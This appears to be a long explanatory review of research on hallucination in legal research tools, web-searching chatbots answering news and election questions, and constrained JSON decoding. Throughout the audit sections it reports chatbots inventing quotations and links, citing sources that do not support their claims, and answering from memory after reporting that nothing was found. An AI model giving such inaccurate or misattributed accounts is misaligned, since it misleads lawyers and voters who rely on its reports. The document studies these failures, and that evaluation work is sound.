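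*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that two commercial tools gave an outdated standard in answer to a question about abortion law. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI repeated the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned but that describes the law under *Casey*. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI contradicted the three articles it cited, which all discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. However, the researchers could not see which passages had reached the model.

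### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so that they couldn't pick the questions that tools got wrong. The undue burden question was the one exception, because they had already tried it. The questions were of four types:

- 80 general research questions, including some from practice bar exams
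- 70 questions that depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel
- 30 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular opinion

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they asked GPT-4, which had no access to documents.

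The researchers graded by hand whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. For example, "The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The researchers counted incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. A grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with 41 of the 48 checked.

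This definition of "grounded" requires more than faithfulness to the supplied documents. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model describes it accurately, the answer is faithful to its source but misgrounded.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
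| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions in Magesh and colleagues' study, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing one model with and without documents. The Westlaw tool's rate was 10 points lower, but much of that difference may come from answering fewer questions. When it did give a complete answer, the study found no statistically significant difference in trustworthiness from GPT-4's. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstaining and may have raised its hallucination rate.

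Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If errors were equally likely in every word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its error rate from 17% to 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between their error rates.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

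In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a lender does not get back "any part" of the money it lost by receiving a fraudster's collateral, but Westlaw's tool gave the opposite as the court's holding.

In another answer, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited described only an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. In a third answer, it wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

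Lexis+ AI described a California rule on car searches as good law while citing the case that overturned it. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, the tool offered a real case by a different judge. They suspect the search matched the name to a short order that used the word "judge" nine times and had a plaintiff named William Luther.

To find out why the tools hallucinated, Magesh and colleagues compared each answer with the list of documents the tool had found. An error could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

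| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The tool used a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's search often found useful documents that the model then misread. A better search engine would not fix those errors. Searching can also require legal reasoning. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The question was really about negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI found articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

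### Objections to the study

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and left out Westlaw's tool. Critics rightly called this unfair, because Practical Law is a collection of guides and templates, not a database of cases. Thomson Reuters told LawNext, a legal technology news site, that the product was not intended for this kind of legal research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added results showing that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI (LawNext, 2024).

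The publishers also used a narrower definition of hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but meant made-up cases and statutes. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, and told LawNext that its own analysis had found a much lower rate than the study's. A tool that rarely invents cases can still misdescribe many real ones, so these claims don't contradict the results. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would count as free of hallucinations under the narrow definition. They consider misdescribed cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice the error.

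The questions were also deliberately difficult. Magesh and colleagues accept that their hallucination rates aren't estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. Difficult questions are reasonable for their purpose, which was to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination.

The study's age weakens it more than any of these objections do. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, just after the researchers tested the old one. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls it foolish to cite the study against these companies in 2026, because the tools are now much better. The article also calls it foolish to claim that models never hallucinate, and notes that LexisNexis has changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post about its citations.

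The kind of error the study described still occurs. In April 2026 a US appeals court criticised a lawyer in *U.S. v. Farris* over a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A single case can't show how common such errors are.

### A reasoning model against a RAG tool

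Reasoning and retrieval might prevent different mistakes. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial with 127 law students. The students were given six assignments, such as drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a RAG tool from the legal publisher vLex (Law Quadrangle, 2025).

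Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, according to preprint figures in LawNext (2025). The o1-preview model also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. But the graders found 11 hallucinations in the work done with it. They found 3 in the work done with Vincent, about as many as in the work done without AI.

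These are small numbers for roughly 250 assignments per tool. If the two tools were equally likely to cause each of the 14 hallucinations, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The tools also differed in more than retrieval, since Vincent supplies ready-made prompts. And the students could correct a tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the trial measured how well people worked with the tools, not how often the tools were wrong. Still, the results suggest the two approaches have different strengths, and Schwarcz and colleagues expect larger gains from combining them.

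### The Vals comparison with lawyers

By July 2025 ChatGPT could search the web by default, so it no longer had to rely on memory either. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by Vals AI, which tests AI products, compared ChatGPT with three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions from law firms. Lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

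LawNext (2025) reports that ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the three legal tools scored 78% to 81%, and the lawyers scored 71%. The legal tools averaged 76% for the quality of their sources, compared with 70% for ChatGPT.

These accuracy scores are average marks out of 3, so they don't establish LLRX's claim that roughly one answer in five contained errors. An average of 80% could mean that a fifth of the answers got no marks and the rest got full marks, or that three fifths lost one mark for minor errors and the rest got full marks. The scores therefore can't be compared with the Stanford rates.

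Vals AI also told the tools where to look, for example by adding "Search federal case law", which made retrieval easier than it would often be in practice. The best-known products were missing because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and vLex withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching. A consultant who worked on the test told the site that the test had left out research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

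A tool can go wrong before it reads any documents, as happened with a question about the remedies California law provides "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised that it was about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products, which scored between 3% and 80%, treated it as a question about real estate, failed to find the right provisions, or both.

### A 2026 test of search methods and models

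Published tests of commercial tools can't show how much of an error comes from the search and how much from the model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built their own systems by pairing two search methods, keyword matching and vector comparison, with four models. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. They split each answer into claims and counted the answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

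| Answers with at least one such claim | GDPR, keywords | GDPR, vectors | Civil code, keywords | Civil code, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

The best search method depended on the model. GPT-5 did better with keyword search on both sets of laws, and GPT-4 did better with vector search. A company that upgrades its model may therefore have to reconsider its search method.

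Error rates also look much worse per answer than per claim. With keyword search, 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were faulty, but its answers averaged about 18 claims. If errors were independent, 24% of 18-claim answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one, close to the 20.1% observed.

Many of these claims were unsupported but not necessarily false. The paper also reports rates that are meant to count only contradicted claims. These can't be higher than the rates in the table if they count fewer claims, but some are. On the civil code, for example, GPT-5's rate with keyword search is 8.3% in the table and 16.6% when only contradicted claims are supposed to count.

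Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates when legal experts wrote false-premise questions, whereas Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake in the Stanford test. The Stanford team counted a refusal as correct on these questions if the tool reported finding no relevant sources, which probably made the tools look better.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

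In the Vals test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or law, then answered from memory anyway. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in general question answering. The paper calls a context sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

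Researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the text supplied with a question was sufficient to answer it, and its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort questions from three standard tests, in one of which more than half the questions came with insufficient text. When the text was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 usually answered well but made some mistakes. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Smaller models often answered wrongly or declined to answer even when the text was sufficient.

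Documents that don't answer a question can still make a model less likely to abstain, probably because a page on the right subject contains names, dates and rules that look like answers. The effect may resemble a case in which Claude wrongly attributed a paper to Andrej Karpathy after recognising his name weakened its tendency to decline. Joren and colleagues did not look inside the models, so this explanation is untested.

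A model that abstained whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the text was insufficient, sometimes by combining partial information in it with what they already knew. Joren and colleagues instead decided when a model should answer by using both its confidence and a judgment of whether the text was sufficient. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

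A sufficiency check would not have caught the error about abortion law. An opinion from 2005 that applies the undue burden standard contains a plausible answer, so it counts as sufficient. By design, the definition allows the text to be wrong, because a system answering a new question has no known correct answer to check the text against.

### Which errors retrieval removes

Retrieval works best against errors that come from missing or outdated knowledge. It can supply a statute passed after the model's training or the year of an obscure case. Software can also prevent purely invented cases by checking that every citation matches a document in the database.

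Retrieving a case doesn't establish that it supports the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the case supports the claim for the relevant place, date and type of court. To pass such a test, a model has to distinguish what a court decided from what a party argued, and notice when a later decision changed the law.

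Other software can do some of this work. Legal publishers already flag overruled cases, but Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool used the flags badly. It sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software had blocked the citation but not the sentence. Without citations, the claims most likely to be false were the hardest to check. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes newer systems that can search again after reading the first results. Such a system could find *Reynolds*, identify that it relies on *Casey*, and then look up whether *Casey* is still good law, but only if the model detects that the second search is necessary.

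Even the 2024 tools sometimes managed this kind of reasoning. One question asked whether a six-year time limit applied to certain claims by dismissed whistleblowers. It came from a Supreme Court case about an ambiguous law that Congress had since amended. Lexis+ AI explained that the premise was mistaken and cited the amended law.

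## Chatbots that search the web for news and civic facts

Legal research tools search a collection that a publisher has chosen and edited. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini search the open web, where pages contradict each other, go out of date and are sometimes written to mislead. The model often also decides whether to search. If it answers from memory, it can't account for anything that happened after its training.

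Claude models usually search the web when someone asks about an election. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 searched in response to 92% of more than 600 test prompts about the US midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 in response to 95%. Campaign workers monitored chatbots during California's 2026 primary and found that answers kept up with the race when models searched, according to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026). Some answers from memory discussed a prominent candidate's 2020 presidential run and missed that he was now running for governor.

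### What the broadcasters tested

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. The broadcasters began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own sources where possible. Those that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

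A group of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

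The 20% includes misquotations. The last column below leaves them out and covers only general factual accuracy, calculated from the study's published counts.

| Answers with a significant problem | Any kind | Sourcing | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

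Gemini had by far the worst overall result but made the fewest serious factual errors, although it made more minor ones than the other chatbots. Someone who saw only the overall result would probably conclude that Gemini invented the most.

### Invented facts and missing links

An answer could fail on sourcing if it had no links, credited the wrong outlet, or cited a page that didn't support a claim. Of Gemini's answers, 42% had no link to a specific page, and 54% contained sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News". It linked to five pages, none of them from CBC, though what it wrote about the fires could still have been true.

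The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the request for a particular broadcaster's sources, which most people would never make. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing problem from 31% to 18%.

Chatbots also invent sources and links, which the EBU and BBC's companion toolkit for developers lists separately from wrong attributions. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave links to pages that didn't exist. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotations from the Unite union and the city council that appear to be made up. It also misquoted a complaint by Unite's general secretary, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" inside the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

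Perplexity's version keeps the general secretary's meaning and the £8,000 figure but changes most of her wording, whereas a program that only fetched text would have copied her words. The error therefore arose while the model was writing, not from a failed search.

The journalists were grading how assistants treated their employers' work, and broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between companies but not a general bias against all of them. The models are also old by now. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Assistants were already improving then. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, though some of that fall may reflect easier questions, because the second round had fewer fast-moving stories.

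Assistants also became less likely to decline questions, refusing 0.5% of them compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU and BBC cite similar findings from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In its tests, chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and answered all of them a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts that produced a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

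Answering more questions explains part of that rise. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, so 18/69, or 26%, of their answers contained a false claim. If they had answered every prompt at that error rate, the overall rate would have risen to 26%. The other nine points may have come from harder questions among the prompts they used to decline, or from searches that led them to false pages.

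### The same questions every day

A one-off test can't detect a chatbot that answers correctly one day and wrongly the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such changes in 2026 by asking several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria:

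- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- **Transparency:** whether the answer cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises when its knowledge may be out of date
- **Consistency:** whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rewords the question
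- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims surrounding the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. Voters must show photo ID at council elections in England but not in Scotland, so an answer that accurately reported an English council's website could still be wrong for someone in Glasgow.

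Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Repeating the questions daily reveals such changes but not their cause. The software usually picks each token partly at random, search results change, and companies update their models without much notice, and any of these could change an answer.

Asking 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot. That is plenty to catch a chatbot that gets a question wrong one day in five, an error that a single test would miss 80% of the time. But the answers cover only 22 questions, so they reveal little about how the chatbot handles other subjects.

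Chatbots can also give a wrong answer when a correct page is on the web. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) tested models on fake images and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles about those images and claims.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Someone who gets the wrong voting deadline from a chatbot may lose the chance to vote. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resembled what people look up. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics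 in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming each product supplied the same number of answers. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

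NPR asked the companies to comment for its story on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that its internal comparison had found similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", apparently meaning a separate NPR test in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

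Anthropic's objection matters because the website has features that the developer interface lacks, such as a banner that links people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner gives voters somewhere to check, but it doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer below it.

Claude's poor result in the voting test is also hard to explain by a failure to search. In Anthropic's April test, Opus 4.7 skipped the search for 8% of prompts. At that rate, skipped searches could account for at most 8 errors in 100, not 33. Unless Claude searched much less often in the voting test, most of its errors came after it had searched.

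### The same model with and without search

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested two models with and without web search, a comparison that audits of chatbots with search don't provide. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming, taking many of the legal ones from Magesh and colleagues' Stanford test. Another model asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation had three answers. The instructions required the tested models to cite a source for every factual claim.

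An automatic grader picked out claims, opened the cited sources and checked the claims against them. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or if the source didn't support what the model had written. For programming, the grader judged whole answers and looked for packages or functions that don't exist. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, the grader agreed with them 97% of the time about references and 88% about content.

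| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus did slightly worse in programming. Search may have helped less in law because some of the legal questions come from bar exams and require the model to apply a rule to an invented set of facts. One asks whether a witness may testify that a mechanic had talked of visiting his mother in a distant city. A search can find the hearsay rule, but the model still has to apply it to the mechanic's statement.

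These rates include true claims attached to the wrong paper, so they don't measure how many statements are false. Without search, a model has to recall the source as well as the fact, which makes its score look worse. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus.

Unsupported content was harder to reduce. With search on, about 53 of every 100 claims GPT-5.2 made about research were faulty, including about 46 whose reference was sound but didn't support them. For Opus, the figures were about 30 and 23. This was partly because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between them.

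Search works much better for short questions with one settled answer, like those in SimpleQA. GPT-4o scored around 40% on that test without search, but Fan and colleagues cite 90% for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so scores have little room to rise.

A model that chooses when to search has to detect when it lacks the information to answer. Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about made-up artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the made-up items and did worse on the obscure ones. They may have just enough information about an obscure subject to attempt an answer, much as Claude did when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name. If so, a model may skip the search on questions where it most needs one.

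### Whether audits predict everyday errors

The rate in everyday use depends on what people ask. If a share w₁ of their questions are of one type, with error rate e₁, a share w₂ are of another type, and so on, then

everyday error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

An audit estimates error rates for the questions it includes and usually weights them equally, but the overall rate users encounter depends on how often they ask each question. In the EBU and BBC study, the share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing was 9% for the question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup and 47% for the one about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. If 80% of people's questions were like the first and 20% like the second, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 47, or about 17%. With the proportions reversed, the same assistants would have a rate of about 39%.

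HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard, so its rates almost certainly overstate everyday error. But even audits of ordinary election questions disagree. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, *Time*, 2026) describes another study, in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer isn't necessarily wrong, and the three studies used different questions and products, so none of them refutes the 13.9% in Gardner's release.

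That figure is probably the closest to everyday use because the prompts came from real searches. But people may phrase chatbot questions differently from Google searches, and the test covered only closely contested races. Audits are more useful for comparing products on the same questions and finding what kinds of mistakes they make.

### Errors of finding, reading and reasoning

A chatbot that searches the web can fail to find the right page, misread a page it finds, or draw the wrong conclusion from what it reads.

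Some errors begin with the search. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 3,000 guides, found that chatbots often made mistakes by citing inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly written by AI. Such an answer is faithful to its source but factually wrong. Language can also lead a search to the wrong pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first.

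In other cases the chatbot found a suitable page but misread it. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were meant to punish the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

Two of the clearest failures of reasoning were about famous people. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one. Asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April, but didn't infer that he was no longer Pope.

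The EBU and BBC's counts give a rough idea of how often the assistants misread their sources. Of the 464 answers with a significant factual problem, 288 (62%) inaccurately reproduced the broadcaster's own content while citing it as a source. This suggests the assistant had usually found a real article and then misrepresented it, but some may have answered from memory and added a link afterwards. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims.

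A more direct test would give the model the right page and ask the question again. If the error disappears, the search was at fault; otherwise, the model misread the page or reasoned badly from it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database of evidence the most promising current aid, which suggests that search plays a large role in fact-checking errors. But better evidence would not have fixed Copilot's answer about the Pope, which already included the date of his death.

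## What fixed output formats do to accuracy

A program that uses a model's answers to book meetings needs the date in one field and the duration in another. For software like this, developers often make the model answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which pairs field names with values, as in {"year": 1954}. A schema states which fields the output must have and which values each may take, and constrained decoding forces the model to follow it. Since 2024 researchers have argued about whether answering in a fixed format makes models reason less well.

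### How constrained decoding works

Suppose a schema requires one field, "year", containing four digits. Generation then goes as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
2. Software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, given the text so far. At the start, only a token that begins with an opening brace could.
3. The software masks all the other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
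4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

For an allowed token, the formula is

new probability = old probability / Z

where Z is the sum of the old probabilities of all the allowed tokens. For any other token, the new probability is 0. Suppose that, when it reaches the year, the model gives 0.3 to "1", 0.1 to "2" and 0.6 to "null", which would leave the field empty. The schema rules out "null", so Z is 0.4, and "1" rises to 0.75 and "2" to 0.25.

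The output is always valid if the model finishes before reaching its length limit. But the software checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model was to write one.

### How masking can hide failures

In an invented example, a model starts its output with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1). After A, only 1% of the continuations it would write fit the required format, while after B all of them do. A leads to a wrong answer and B to the right one.

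Suppose a model starts its output with the letter A 90% of the time, and 99% of its continuations after A are invalid. Without constraints, 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1% of outputs are visibly invalid, 0.9% are valid but wrong, and 10% are right. Masking doesn't change how often the model picks A, because a valid output can follow either letter. After A, it blocks the invalid continuations and scales up the probability of the valid 1% to 100%, so 90% of all outputs are valid but wrong and 10% are still right. Another approach is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again. About 92% (10/10.9) of the valid outputs are then right.

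| | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| Masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Resampling until valid | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

Accuracy was 10% with or without masking, but masking made the failures impossible for a program to detect. Without it, a program could have flagged 89.1% of the outputs as faulty.

Resampling would take about nine attempts on average here (1/0.109). JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* argues that retrying multiplies costs, adds seconds or minutes, and may never succeed. According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), several methods are meant to approximate the result of resampling.

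Resampling does better in this example only because the invalid outputs would also have been wrong. If A led to the right answer, masking would raise the share of right outputs from 0.9% to 90%, while resampling would raise it only to 8.3%. Masking therefore helps when a model would answer correctly but makes formatting mistakes, and does harm when those mistakes are a sign that the answer is wrong.

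### The dispute that began in 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% when it answered in ordinary text and 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON. When the prompt also specified the fields, its score fell to 49.3%. The researchers concluded that format restrictions reduce a model's ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more.

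Some of their other results point to narrower causes. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field in every reply, so it answered before writing any reasoning. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often did as well as ordinary text or better. When Tam and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini with a newer feature that enforces a full schema, its scores on the three reasoning tasks were all within about 3 points of its scores in ordinary text, and one was higher.

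Dottxt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts for JSON and for ordinary text were different. One JSON prompt contained the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a prompt that described the format and included a solved example, then ran Llama 3 8B with and without constraints. The model scored higher with constraints on all three reasoning tasks: 77% against 73% on the last-letter task, and 78% against 77% and 44% against 41% on the other two.

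Kurt also criticised Tam and colleagues for using a second model to extract answers from ordinary text. In one set of recorded replies, a strict text search found the right answer in 35% of cases, while the second model found it in 57%. A measured gap between formats can therefore depend on how researchers extract the answers.

These reruns are better evidence for the complaint about prompts than for dottxt's claim that structure improves performance. A gain of 4 points on 150 questions is six questions. Kurt's schema also required the answer to be exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers as well as enforcing a format.

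### Formats with no room for steps

A format that has room only for the answer can stop a model from reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the format allows only "0" or "1", the model has to answer in one token, without writing any steps. Under standard assumptions, no model with a fixed number of layers can then solve the problem for networks of every size. This limit disappears if the format lets the model write intermediate steps before the answer.

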